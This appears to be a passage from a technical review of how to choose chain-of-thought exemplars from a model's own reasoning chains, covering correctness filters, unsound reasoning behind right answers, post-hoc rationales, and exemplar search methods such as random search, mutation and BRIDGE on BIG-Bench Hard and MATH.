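They sorted the faults they found into six kinds. The one in their title, the miracle step, is a sudden jump to the correct result after some confused working. Others include declaring a rule true for all cases after checking a few, and numerical coincidence, as when someone reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In the most common fault, which was milder, the model applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, for instance dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Unsound chains therefore differ greatly in their value as exemplars, since a reader could learn the right method from a solution that skips one check but nothing useful from one that crosses out sixes.

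Mang and colleagues also found 32 questions that the small model answered correctly at least once in 32 tries, but always with flawed reasoning. Stronger models did better on the same questions, but the reasoning was still flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 tries, the small model produced at least one chain that passed a check of its reasoning on 26.7% of problems, 31 percentage points below the share on which it found a right answer. The checker was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed well but not perfectly with human experts.

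Human checking gives similar results. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions step by step and found that the share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, as the formula predicts when s falls. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights had a lower share of flawed solutions than the much larger general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) measured P(sound | correct) directly on Olympiad problems and found that leading models of the time often reached the right final answer despite errors in their reasoning.

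The clearest case of a low s is in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025), which tested models on 50 problems, some of the form "Is it possible to…". Mixtral 8x7B got four final answers right, but the solution behind each one was wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview got 32 right, only two of them with wrong solutions. A correctness filter would have accepted all 36, including the six with wrong solutions.

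Unusual reasoning can still be sound, however. On GSM8K, Zelikman and colleagues found that when a chain used far fewer steps than the official solution, the model had usually got the answer right by accident. But a rule that discarded short chains would also have discarded one that was better than the official solution. In that problem, a van carries 180 bottles of several kinds, and the driver leaves half of each kind at the first house. The official solution works out each kind separately, while the model halved 180.

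### Reasoning written to fit an answer

Ye and colleagues raise a different objection to the filter, which applies even to chains that read well. They call a chain faithful if it affected the answer, and post-hoc if the model had already chosen the answer and wrote the chain to justify it. Zelikman and colleagues point out that even though a model writes the chain before the answer, it could implicitly pick the answer as soon as it has read the question and then produce reasoning to match. In one example of this, their model was asked where Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France. It wrote that people wait for flights at airports and then answered "train station", which was the labelled answer. The researchers had trained this model partly on questions with hints, and it had learned to copy the hinted answer.

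Most post-hoc chains would not be so easy to spot. Write x for the question, r for the chain and y for the answer. If the question determines the chain and the chain determines the answer, their joint probability is

P(x, r, y) = P(x) · P(r | x) · P(y | r)

If the question determines the answer, and the chain is then written to fit them both, it is

P(x, r, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(r | x, y)

The second equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three quantities, so a post-hoc process can reproduce any pattern of questions, chains and answers that a faithful process generates. Ye and colleagues call this observational equivalence. The reverse does not hold, because the faithful equation also assumes that the question carries no further information about the answer once the chain is known. Data could show that this assumption is false, but no amount of data could rule out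 the post-hoc process. The assumption is also too strict for real models, which can still use the question when they write the answer, so most chains probably influence the answer without fully determining it.

The filter checks only the final answer, so it can't distinguish a chain that led to the answer from one written to justify it. With rationalization, every chain is post-hoc by design, because the model is given the correct answer before it writes the chain.

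Faithfulness may not matter for a prompt, because the target model reads only the text of an exemplar. If a faithful chain and a post-hoc chain contain the same words, they have the same effect on the next answer. An exemplar needs to be instructive, which depends on its text. A model might remember the answer to a well-known problem and then write out a good textbook solution, which would be a good exemplar even though it is post-hoc. The rectangle chain could be faithful, because the model may really have got 16 by confusing area with perimeter, but it is still a bad exemplar.

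Faithfulness could still matter indirectly. A model that already has its answer can skip steps or leave gaps, as in a miracle step, and still give that answer, but those faults would be visible in the text. Ye and colleagues run a related test, checking whether a chain's reasoning still works on a similar problem. They acknowledge that passing this test is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. That limitation may not matter for building prompts, since an exemplar is supposed to provide reasoning that carries over to other problems.

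An exemplar also may not have to be sound. Zelikman and colleagues described the chains that restate the question as opaque to human readers but "perhaps useful to the model". If exemplars mainly show the target model how to lay out its answer, a chain with a logical gap may do that as well as a flawless one. In the context of training, Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that flawed chains mostly teach a model the answers and not how to solve the problems. In a prompt, memorizing an exemplar's answer doesn't help with a new question.

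### The bias toward easy questions

Even if every kept chain were sound, the pool would overrepresent questions the model usually solves. If the model tries each question once, a question it solves 90% of the time is nine times as likely to enter the pool as one it solves 10% of the time. Without rationalization, STaR ended up training on only 25% of the GSM8K training questions, presumably the easier ones.

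*DART-Math* (2024) measured the bias in a published training set built by sampling solutions to MATH problems and keeping the correct ones. MATH grades its problems by difficulty from level 1 to level 5, and level 5 is the largest group in its original training set. After filtering, more than half of the level 5 problems had no solutions left, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of all solutions, the smallest share of any level.

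More tries can correct the imbalance. In the same work, models eventually found a correct answer to over 99% of problems in a 500-problem sample of MATH. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a schedule that gives harder problems more attempts, for example 2, then 10, then 100. But a correct answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning on the questions that need 100 attempts. This trade-off is severe in multiple choice but mild when answers are hard to guess. A builder who wants hard questions in the prompt would do better to read those few chains, or have a stronger model check them, than to rely on the filter.

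The calculation doesn't show how an exemplar affects the target model once it is in the prompt. Only experiments can show whether unsound chains lower accuracy, and whether a rough solution to a hard question helps more than a clean solution to an easy one. The bias toward easy questions also complicates such experiments. If a prompt of filtered chains beats a prompt of unfiltered ones, the filter may have helped by removing bad reasoning or by changing which questions appear. Both prompts have to use the same questions to separate these effects.

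## Experiments comparing correct, unfiltered and wrong chains

Two groups have tested the filter by putting different kinds of chains into prompts. Wan and colleagues found that a model did better with only its correct chains as exemplars than with all of its chains. Chung and colleagues compared wrong chains with the solutions that came with the dataset, and found that models did well with their own chains even when every chain ended in a wrong answer. Both findings can be true because the groups made different comparisons.

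### Four prompts on BIG-Bench Hard

Wan and colleagues took 75 labelled items from each of 16 BBH tasks and had Gemini 1.5 Pro attempt them zero-shot. They then built four prompts per task and ran each with four random seeds, usually on 100 test questions. The last column of the table excludes the bracket-completion task because its scores ranged from 16.8% to 55.5%, which noticeably affects the averages.

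| Exemplars | Number per task | Average accuracy | Average without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, answers only | 75 | 74.2% | 78.1% |
| All questions, unfiltered chains | 75 | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| All questions, rationalized chains | 75 | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Solved questions, correct chains | 51 on average | 79.6% | 81.2% |

The published average for rationalized chains, 78.7%, looks slightly too high, since the 16 task scores average 77.8%.

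Correct chains scored 5.5 points higher than unfiltered ones, or 4.8 points higher without the bracket task. Unfiltered chains did no better than answers alone. Rationalized chains, which the model wrote with the answer in view, scored lower than correct ones only because of the bracket task, where they got 24.5% against 55.5%. On the other 15 tasks, they worked about as well as chains the model had found unaided. All four prompts also scored above 68%, the model's score on the labelled items without exemplars, although that figure comes from different questions.

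The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash gained more from the filter. Its average was 70.3% with unfiltered chains and 80.3% with correct ones, and correct chains scored higher on 14 of the 16 tasks.

Some of Gemini 1.5 Pro's results go against the averages:

| Task | Solved, of 75 | Answers only | Unfiltered | Rationalized | Correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing brackets | 15 | 16.8% | 39.0% | 24.5% | 55.5% |
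| Naming geometric shapes | 42 | 69.0% | 61.8% | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| Recommending movies | 42 | 75.0% | 63.7% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 58 | 76.0% | 52.5% | 64.3% | 62.3% |
| Understanding dates | 61 | 87.2% | 86.0% | 94.8% | 88.8% |
| Ordering adjectives | 70 | 70.8% | 93.2% | 89.5% | 90.2% |

Unfiltered chains beat correct ones on five tasks, including adjective ordering, but by at most three points, or about three test questions. Exemplars with answers but no reasoning did best on movie recommendation and object tracking. They led by almost 12 points on object tracking, though their score there had a standard deviation of seven points across seeds. Leaving the reasoning out of exemplars may therefore work better than any filter on a few tasks.

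### What else changed with the filter

The filter also changed the number and difficulty of the exemplars. The correct-only prompts were about a third shorter and contained only questions the model had solved on its first try.

The number of chains probably mattered little. Wan and colleagues also tried prompts with 10 or 25 correct chains, picked for variety, and these averaged 78.8% and 78.4%, close to the 79.6% for all the correct chains. If going from 10 chains to about 51 makes so little difference, going from 51 to 75 is unlikely to lower the average by five points.

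Excluding the hard questions probably lowered accuracy. In the repeat rounds described earlier, the model retried all 75 questions and the average rose by almost three points. When it retried only the questions it had solved the first time, the average stayed at 79.6% and 79.7%. New chains for the same questions did not raise accuracy, so the gain must have come from the questions the filter had first excluded. The filter thus helped despite its bias toward easy questions.

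Comparing rationalized with unfiltered chains is cleaner, because both prompts used the same 75 questions. Judging by the task scores, rationalized chains were 3.8 points better, or 5.0 without the brackets. The filter also helped more where the model had made more mistakes. Correct chains beat unfiltered ones by an average of 8.3 points on the eight tasks with the fewest solved questions, and by 2.8 points on the other eight. Both results suggest that something about the wrong chains lowered scores.

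The harm may have come from answers that didn't match the reasoning before them, rather than from the faulty reasoning itself. Wan and colleagues describe an unfiltered exemplar as the question, the model's chain and the "target", whether or not the chain led to the correct answer. In their rationalization prompt, "target" means the correct answer, so a wrong chain in the unfiltered prompt was most likely followed by the true label. In the earlier example of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount, the exemplar would work out 40 + 8 = 48 and then give the answer as 50. About a third of the exemplars would have had this fault. They would show the model being prompted that an answer need not follow from the reasoning, which could do more damage than an ordinary mistake.

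### Prompts made entirely of wrong chains

Chung and colleagues sorted each model's sampled chains into a correct set and a wrong set, and appear to have left the wrong chains with their own wrong answers. The Qwen3 models made too few mistakes to fill a wrong set, so for them the researchers used the first chain sampled for each question, right or wrong. The comparison prompts contained the dataset's own solutions.

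In the main experiment, all the self-written sets generally beat the dataset's solutions. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new exemplars in five random orders. The table gives these results on MATH problems, with the score for the dataset's solutions before each arrow and that for the model's own chains after it.

| Target model | Problems | Own chains | 16 exemplars | 64 exemplars |
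|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Geometry | Wrong | 23.6% → 35.6% | 26.0% → 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Geometry | Wrong | 58.4% → 61.1% | 57.7% → 60.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Number theory | First sampled | 83.5% → 83.6% | 88.0% → 91.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Number theory | First sampled | 86.3% → 89.3% | 88.9% → 93.3% |

Llama's gain of 12 points from wrong chains was measured against the dataset's solutions, which were a weak baseline for this model. Its accuracy with them had a standard deviation of 3.6 to 8.1 points across orderings, compared with less than two points with its own wrong chains. Chung and colleagues also found that adding more of the dataset's solutions often made models without reasoning training perform worse. Llama's own chains, even wrong ones, may have interfered with its reasoning less than the dataset's solutions did.

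These repeat runs do not include correct chains for Llama or Qwen2.5, so they show how far wrong chains beat the dataset's solutions but not how much a filter would have added. The Qwen3 results are little help in measuring the filter's effect either, because nearly all the first-sampled chains would have passed it. Comparing correct and wrong sets directly is also a problem because the wrong set will contain harder questions, since questions the model always solves have no wrong chains and those it never solves have no correct ones. Avoiding this requires limiting both sets to questions the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't.

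The evidence that the advantage of self-written chains shrinks as models get stronger is weak. In the main experiment, the advantage was smaller for Qwen3 14B than for Qwen3 8B. In the repeat runs on number theory, however, it was larger for the 14B model, at 3.7 points versus 1.8 when averaged over four prompt lengths. On geometry, the advantage was 9.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B, but these models differ in much more than strength.

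### Chains from people and from stronger models

On number theory, Qwen3 8B did better with a stronger model's chains when the prompt was short, but better with its own when it was long. With 16 exemplars, it scored 86.3% using the stronger model's chains and 83.6% using its own. With 128, the scores were 81.2% and 88.5%. It is therefore worth testing both kinds of chain for a short prompt. On geometry, Llama 3.1 8B did at least as well with its own wrong chains as with a stronger model's chains at every prompt length, and up to 2.6 points better.

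In *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 questions with their correct answers and asked it to explain the answers, a method called rationalization. They then repeated this with the same questions and random wrong answers. They tested prompts with five exemplars each on two sets of medical exam questions (MedMCQA and MedQA) and one set of everyday knowledge questions (StrategyQA).

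| Exemplars | MedMCQA | MedQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.7% | 52.1% | 46.8% |
| Human-written chains | 53.1% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Own explanations of correct answers | 56.6% | 59.6% | 59.7% |
| Own explanations of wrong answers | 56.0% | 59.4% | 59.1% |

Exemplars that argued for wrong answers lowered the score by at most 0.6 points. They were still consistent, since each explanation led to the wrong answer printed after it. The result also depends on the task. Five exemplars can't teach a model much medicine, so it has to answer new questions with facts from its training, even when the exemplars are wrong. A wrong exemplar could do more harm on problems that require a particular method.

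For the scores in the table, GPT-3.5 wrote five different explanations per question and the researchers picked one at random, which accounts for part of the advantage over human-written chains. With a single explanation per question, GPT-3.5's chains beat the human-written ones by only 0.1 to 2.4 points.

Zhao and colleagues also had five models write explanations for one another. Four of the five did best with their own. Llama 2 7B, the weakest, scored 30.6% with its own explanations, 28.4% with answers alone and 18.1% with explanations from GPT-3.5. The exception, Phi-3-mini, scored 57.7% with GPT-3.5's explanations and 57.1% with its own. For most of the models, accuracy rose with the overlap in wording between the exemplars and the explanations the model would have written itself.

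To test whether the resemblance caused the gain, the researchers fine-tuned some of the explaining models on 500 explanations written by the model they were meant to help. Phi-3-mini's accuracy with Mistral 7B's explanations rose from 54.4% before Mistral 7B was fine-tuned to 59.3% after. This is good evidence that familiar wording helps. However, 59.3% is also higher than the 57.1% Phi-3-mini reached with its own explanations, so resemblance can't be the only thing that makes an exemplar useful.

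### Which mistakes do harm

In *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 write complete exemplars, both questions and answers, for each test question, without labels or filtering. The score on MATH was 33.5% with these exemplars and 31.2% with human-written ones. On GSM8K, the scores were 77.0% and 77.4%, respectively.

They then read the exemplars behind 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers on GSM8K. All five exemplars were right for 13 of the correct answers but only two of the incorrect ones. Wrong exemplars may have caused some of the wrong answers, but question difficulty could also explain the difference. The model wrote the exemplars to resemble the test question, so a hard question would tend to produce both bad exemplars and a wrong answer, even if the exemplars had no effect.

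The other seven correct answers came after at least one faulty exemplar, and in three cases all five were faulty. Li and colleagues report that the faults were often slips in calculation, badly posed questions or answers that the program had extracted wrongly, and less often errors of logic. A correctness filter does not distinguish between these kinds of fault. With only 40 answers inspected, the finding is suggestive at best, but it could explain why a set of wrong chains can still be useful, since many of them may be mostly right.

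### Labelling mistakes as mistakes

Wrong chains might be more useful if the prompt says they are wrong. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ordinary exemplars with eight that showed a wrong solution, labelled as incorrect, before the correct one. Including the mistakes improved Llama 3 70B's scores on all four mathematics benchmarks, for example from 91.8% to 93.3% on GSM8K and from 43.9% to 48.4% on PRM800K, a set of competition problems taken from MATH. Explaining the mistakes brought no consistent further gain. Cohere's smaller Command R did worse with the mistakes included, dropping from 63.1% to 60.5% on GSM8K and from 77.6% to 70.1% on ASDiv, another set of word problems. The wrong solutions came from older Llama models, so the experiment doesn't test a model's own mistakes.

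Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, used the target model's own mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted half of each dataset zero-shot, and a program sorted its chains into a correct pool and a wrong pool. For every new question, one prompt contained the two most similar correct chains, and another contained one correct and one wrong chain, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes in the wrong one. Including the wrong chain lowered accuracy on four of seven datasets, for example from 73.1% to 71.7% on GSM8K, and made no difference on the other three.

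Their own method keeps the wrong chains out of the prompt and uses them to choose correct ones. It finds a failed question similar to the new one, then adds the correct chain whose question is closest to the failed one. The better of its two versions beat two randomly chosen correct chains on every dataset, by 7.3 points on a task of joining the last letters of words but by less than a point on GSM8K. These margins overstate the method's advantage, because the better version was picked for each dataset after seeing the scores. On GSM8K, it also barely beat zero-shot prompting, at 78.6% against 78.3%. For a prompt that uses the model's own chains, the safer choice is to leave the wrong ones out and record which questions the model failed.

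### Correct steps or a familiar style

The results fit two explanations of how exemplars help. Exemplars may provide correct steps that the target model can reuse, in which case the filter matters because it removes bad steps. Or they may provide a style and format that the model can easily continue. Self-written chains would then help because their wording is close to what the model already tends to produce, and a few mistakes would do little harm.

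In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the filter helped most on tasks with many wrong chains. This seems to support the view that correct steps matter, but the style account predicts the same result if those chains were followed by the true label, because the exemplars would then have shown the model reasoning that disagreed with the answer. In the experiments of Chung and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, wrong chains were followed by their own wrong answers, so the reasoning and answer still agreed. This is probably the most important difference between the studies, though their tasks and models also differ. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) separates errors in reasoning from errors in answers by using some exemplars with correct reasoning and false answers, and others with false reasoning and correct answers.

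Correct exemplars do not always help. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in exemplars and updated the answers so that every exemplar stayed correct. Accuracy could still drop substantially, especially with small models and hard tasks.

Fine-tuning experiments offer some support for each account. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Gemma 2 2B on MATH solutions. It scored 17% after training on human-written solutions and up to 23% after training on chains from a larger Gemma model. Even chains with wrong answers worked better than the human solutions. Having a model reword the human solutions also improved the results, which suggests that style matters. Correctness mattered far more on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Three models scored between 34%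 and 38% after training on correct chains, but only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that training on 50 incorrect solutions worked about as well as training on 50 correct ones. How much correct steps matter may therefore depend on the task, and training results may not apply to prompts.

An experiment that separates the accounts would need the same questions, in the same order, in every prompt. They should be questions that the target model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so that each has both a correct and a wrong chain in the model's own words. Five prompts would be enough:

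| Exemplars | Steps | Wording | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's correct chain | Correct | Model's own | Correct |
| Model's wrong chain with its own answer | Faulty | Model's own | Wrong, but follows from the steps |
| Model's wrong chain with the true label | Faulty | Model's own | Correct, but contradicts the steps |
| Human solution | Correct | Human | Correct |
| Human solution, reworded by the model | Correct | Model's own | Correct |

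Someone would have to check the steps of the correct chains, because faulty steps can still lead to a right answer. If exemplars teach steps, the model's correct chains should clearly beat its wrong chains with their own answers, and rewording the human solutions should change little. If exemplars supply a familiar style, those correct and wrong chains should score about the same, and rewording the human solutions should help. If only the wrong chains with the true label scored low, that would mean the contradiction between chain and label lowers the score. A builder could then get much of the filter's benefit by keeping the answer each chain reached.

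## Choosing among correct chains, by rule and by search

A model that solves 50 of 75 labelled questions leaves 50 correct chains in the exemplar pool, but some work much better in a prompt than others. A builder can choose among them by rule, for example by taking the longest chains, or by search, which means testing several candidate prompts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. Search takes far more computation but has given better results on average. Much of its advantage comes from a few tasks where one way of laying out the reasoning works far better than the rest.

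### Six selection rules

The table lists the common rules. The last column covers only the choice itself, not the labels that the correctness filter needs anyway.

| Rule | What it picks | Assumption behind it | Needs labels to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any chains from the pool | Correct chains are about equally useful | No |
| Nearest question | Chains whose questions most resemble the new one | Similar questions have similar solutions | No |
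| Diversity (Auto-CoT) | One chain from each group of similar questions | Exemplars should cover the whole range of a task | No |
| Longest chain (complexity-based prompting) | Chains with the most steps | Long solutions demonstrate more reasoning | No |
| Most uncertain question (Active Prompting) | Questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree most | Exemplars help most where the model is unsure | No |
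| Hard but answerable (Iter-CoT) | Questions the model first got wrong and later solved | Easy exemplars teach little, and very hard ones mislead | Yes |

The nearest-question and diversity rules need a measure of how alike two questions are. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If e(q) is the vector of a new question and e(x) that of a question in the pool, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

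s(q, x) = e(q) · e(x) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(x)‖)

The nearest-question rule takes the k pool questions most similar to the new question. This builds a different prompt for every new question, so a provider can't reuse stored computation for the exemplars. The diversity rule builds one prompt for the whole task. A clustering program divides the question vectors into k groups, and the question closest to the centre of each group goes into the prompt with its chain.

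Active Prompting measures uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times and counting the different answers. If ten samples contain four different answers, the disagreement is 4/10. In the original method, people wrote chains for the most uncertain questions. Auto-CoT also started from unlabelled questions, but the model wrote the chains and nobody checked the answers. Someone with labelled items can apply either method's selection rule to chains that have passed the filter.

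Active Prompting and Iter-CoT both favour questions that the model often gets wrong, so with multiple choice many of the chosen chains will have reached the right answer by luck. Checker errors can also cause Iter-CoT to misclassify questions. In the earlier example with six questions, the train question counts as hard but answerable only because the checker rejected a correct first answer. Choosing the longest chains should avoid some lucky guesses, since Zelikman and colleagues found that unusually short chains on GSM8K were often right by accident. But a chain may also be long because the model included irrelevant steps, and the target model has to process those extra tokens with every new question.

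### Random search and mutation

None of these rules checks whether the chosen exemplars help. A search does, by measuring accuracy directly. If P is the pool, V the validation set, I the instruction and M(I, E, x) the model's final answer to question x with exemplars E in the prompt, the aim is to find

E* = argmax (1/|V|) Σ 1( M(I, E, x) = y )

where the sum runs over the questions x and labels y in V, and E can be any set of k chains from P. In words, E* is the set of k exemplars with the highest validation accuracy.

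In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared two simple search methods with three of the rules on 26 BBH tasks. For each task, they used a fifth of the questions, usually 50, both to build the pool and to score the prompts, and kept the rest as the test set. The pool consisted of the target model's correct zero-shot chains for those questions, and every prompt contained three of them.

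In random search, a program draws 32 random sets of three chains, runs the model on all 50 validation questions with each set, and keeps the set with the highest score. That takes 32 × 50 = 1,600 model calls per task. A pool of 30 chains allows 4,060 different sets of three, so the program tries fewer than 1% of them. On average, though, the best of 32 random sets outranks 97% of all sets, which is good enough if many sets are nearly as good as the best one. Scores based on only 50 questions are noisy, so the set the program keeps will usually rank somewhat lower.

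Mutation spends the same 32 evaluations in four generations of eight:

1. The program draws eight random sets of three chains and scores them.
2. It makes eight copies of the best set and, in each copy, swaps one chain for another from the pool.
3. It scores the eight new sets and goes back to step 2 with the best set, until it has scored four generations.

Suppose the set of chains A, B and C scores best in the first generation. The second generation might then include the set A, B and F, or the set A, K and C. Swapping one chain at a time works better than random search if a chain that helps in one set tends to help in others, but it has little advantage if chains only help in particular combinations.

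### Rules against search

The target models in this experiment are old; Google's PaLM 2 dates from 2023. The scores below are useful for comparing ways of choosing exemplars, but they are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

| Exemplars | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 63.1% | 75.1% |
| Three at random | 66.9% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Three nearest | 66.1% | 69.2% | 81.7% |
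| Three diverse | 66.7% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| Random search | 71.2% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| Mutation | 72.9% | 75.8% | 82.4% |

Any three correct chains were much better than none. The nearest and diverse chains did slightly worse than random ones with two of the models and slightly better with the third, so neither rule reliably improved on random selection. Both kinds of search beat all three rules on every model. Mutation led random search by 1.8 points on PaLM 2, tied with it on Gemini 1.0 Pro and fell behind on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so these results give no reason to prefer mutation. The researchers also ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 11 of the tasks, where it scored 59.0% without exemplars, 68.6% with random ones and 76.8% after random search.

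The results differ widely between tasks. With PaLM 2, random search beat random choice on 16 tasks and did worse on the other ten, usually by only a few points. One task, a logic puzzle called "web of lies", accounts for almost 30% of the total gain. Without it, the average advantage of search over random choice drops from 4.2 points to 3.1. Mutation was steadier in one respect, since its exemplars beat the zero-shot prompt on all 26 tasks.

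Search also added little on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. PaLM 2 scored 65.8% without exemplars, 72.1% with random ones and 72.8% after random search. This may be because MMLU has much smaller validation sets, which left fewer questions for comparing prompts. It may also be because many MMLU questions test knowledge, and three solved examples can't supply much of it, however well they are chosen.

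### An exemplar worth forty points

Web of lies gives a chain of claims about who is telling the truth and asks whether the last person is. The answer is yes or no, so guessing scores 50%, and PaLM 2 without exemplars reached only 55.5%. Three random correct chains raised this to 65.5%, and the three found by random search raised it to 97.5%. Wan and colleagues printed an exemplar from a prompt that produced the larger gain. It is shown here slightly reworded, and asks whether Delfina tells the truth.

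| Claim in the question | Line in the reasoning chain |
|---|---|
| Maybelle is truthful. | Maybelle is truthful. |
| Antwan says Maybelle is truthful. | Antwan says Maybelle is truthful, so Antwan is truthful. |
| Audrie says Antwan is truthful. | Audrie says Antwan is truthful, so Audrie is truthful. |
| Ryan says Audrie lies. | Ryan says Audrie lies, so Ryan lies. |
| Delfina says Ryan lies. | Delfina says Ryan lies, so Delfina is truthful. |

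The chain goes through the people in order, repeating each claim and immediately giving a verdict. To write the next line, the model needs only one claim and the verdict just before it, and it can apply the same pattern to any other list of names. The other two exemplars in the prompt may also have contributed.

The same thing happened in a task about dancers who keep swapping partners. A prompt with an improved instruction scored 38% without exemplars and 86% with exemplars that showed the new pairs after every swap. Wan and colleagues report that instructions describing equivalent steps in words had less effect than exemplars the model could copy.

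Searching can also show that a task needs no reasoning. On a sarcasm-detection task, the best exemplars gave the answer directly, and the model did the same despite an instruction to proceed in stages. Accuracy rose from 73% to 87%. No rule in the first table would have selected both the step-by-step layout for the logic puzzle and the bare answers for sarcasm. Choosing the longest chains, for instance, would have made the sarcasm prompt worse.

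These cases also bear on whether exemplars help because their steps are correct or because their style is familiar. All the chains in the pool were correct and in the model's own words, yet some raised the score by over 30 points more than others. The useful chains differed in how they organised the work, and neither the filter nor a general preference for the model's own wording would distinguish them on that basis.

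### Better exemplars or a better instruction

A builder could instead use the same computation to improve the instruction. Wan and colleagues started from "Let's think step by step" and ran four programs that use a second, usually stronger model to revise it. APE has the second model paraphrase the instructions that scored best. ProTeGi has it diagnose the target model's mistakes and rewrite the instruction. PromptAgent does something similar with a more elaborate search. OPRO lists earlier instructions with their scores and prompts the second model for a better one. Each program could evaluate up to 32 prompts. The table gives PaLM 2's average accuracy on BBH.

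| Instruction | No exemplars | Random exemplars | Exemplars from mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.3% | 66.9% | 72.9% |
| OPRO | 63.0% | 68.5% | 73.1% |
| APE | 65.0% | 69.1% | 76.3% |
| PromptAgent | 65.7% | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| ProTeGi | 68.1% | 70.8% | 77.3% |

The best instruction alone reached 68.1%, barely more than the original instruction with three random correct chains. Searching for exemplars gave 72.9%. The search still beat ProTeGi with random exemplars when the researchers cut the search budget to 16 evaluations. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best model in the experiment, the difference was smaller, with mutation alone scoring 82.4% and ProTeGi alone 80.4%.

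Optimizing both the instruction and the exemplars worked best, at 77.3%, but took 64 evaluations. With only 32 evaluations, eight for the instruction and 24 for the exemplars, PaLM 2 still scored 76.4%. Someone with a fixed budget would therefore do well to use some of it on each.

The two kinds of improvement add up partly because the instruction affects the chains in the pool. On a task with long arithmetic expressions, "Let's think step by step" made PaLM 2 write bare lines of arithmetic, so every exemplar in the pool had that form. With exemplars chosen by search from that pool, the model scored only 51.5%. An instruction from APE made the model explain each step in words, but without exemplars the model kept making arithmetic errors and scored 62.5%. With exemplars generated under the new instruction, it scored 75.0%. A search can only choose among the forms in the pool, so it is worth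 using a good instruction to generate the pool.

Some of the improved instructions also contained exemplars. ProTeGi's best instruction for putting adjectives in order included solved questions, which the second model had apparently copied from its list of mistakes. The whole instruction scored 84.5%, the solved questions alone 80.5%, and the instruction without them 71.0%. So part of what these programs gained from rewriting the instruction came from exemplars they had added by accident.

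All four programs date from 2022 and 2023. Newer instruction optimizers, such as GEPA from 2025, may well narrow the gap, so the ranking may no longer hold, but the result is still a reason to try exemplar search alongside instruction optimization.

### BRIDGE: a few good chains rewrite the rest

Much of the same group later asked whether a few well-chosen exemplars could improve all the other chains too. In *From Few to Many*, Wan and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called BRIDGE, which alternates between choosing chains and rewriting them:

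1. The model attempts every labelled question zero-shot, and its correct chains form the pool.
2. A search picks a subset of the pool that scores well on the validation set.
3. With that subset as exemplars, the model attempts every labelled question again. The new correct chains replace the old pool.
4. The program returns to step 2.

The repeat rounds described earlier followed the same procedure without step 2, so all the correct chains from one round went into the prompt for the next.

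BRIDGE doesn't fix the number of exemplars in advance, so with 50 chains there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, about 10¹⁵. It searches them with Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores of the subsets tried so far to decide what to try next. The program first scores 16 random subsets of various sizes. It then fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that estimates the score of any untried subset from the subsets that share exemplars with it. The estimate comes with a margin of uncertainty, which is wide for subsets unlike any that the program has tried. For each subset E, the program works out the expected improvement,

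EI(E) = E[ max(0, h(E) − h_best) ]

where h(E) is the uncertain score and h_best the best one so far. A subset can rank highly because the estimate is high or because the uncertainty leaves room for a surprise. The program tests the subset with the highest expected improvement, updates the estimates, and repeats this until it has used 32 evaluations.

The score h combines accuracy with a preference for small subsets, using weights that change at random from step to step. Preferring small subsets makes it harder to overfit the validation questions. It also limits copying in step 3, where the model attempts the same questions whose answers appear in its exemplars.

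The researchers tested BRIDGE on the same 16 BBH tasks they had used to compare filtered and unfiltered chains, again with 75 labelled items per task. The table shows Gemini 1.5 Pro's results at each stage. The last column is from runs that used random search instead of Bayesian optimization.

| Stage | Average number of exemplars | BRIDGE | With random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct chains | 51 | 79.6% | |
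| First selection | 27 | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| First rewrite | 62 | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| Second selection | 37 | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Second rewrite | 65 | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Third selection | 45 | 86.3% | 84.8% |

Rewriting the pool twice without any selection gave 82.4%, so selection appears to add almost five points. The gain may be slightly smaller, because the 16 task scores behind the 82.4% actually average 83.3%. The researchers also seem to have recommended stopping after two rounds because they had seen these test results. Random search gave most of the benefit of Bayesian optimization and is much easier to program.

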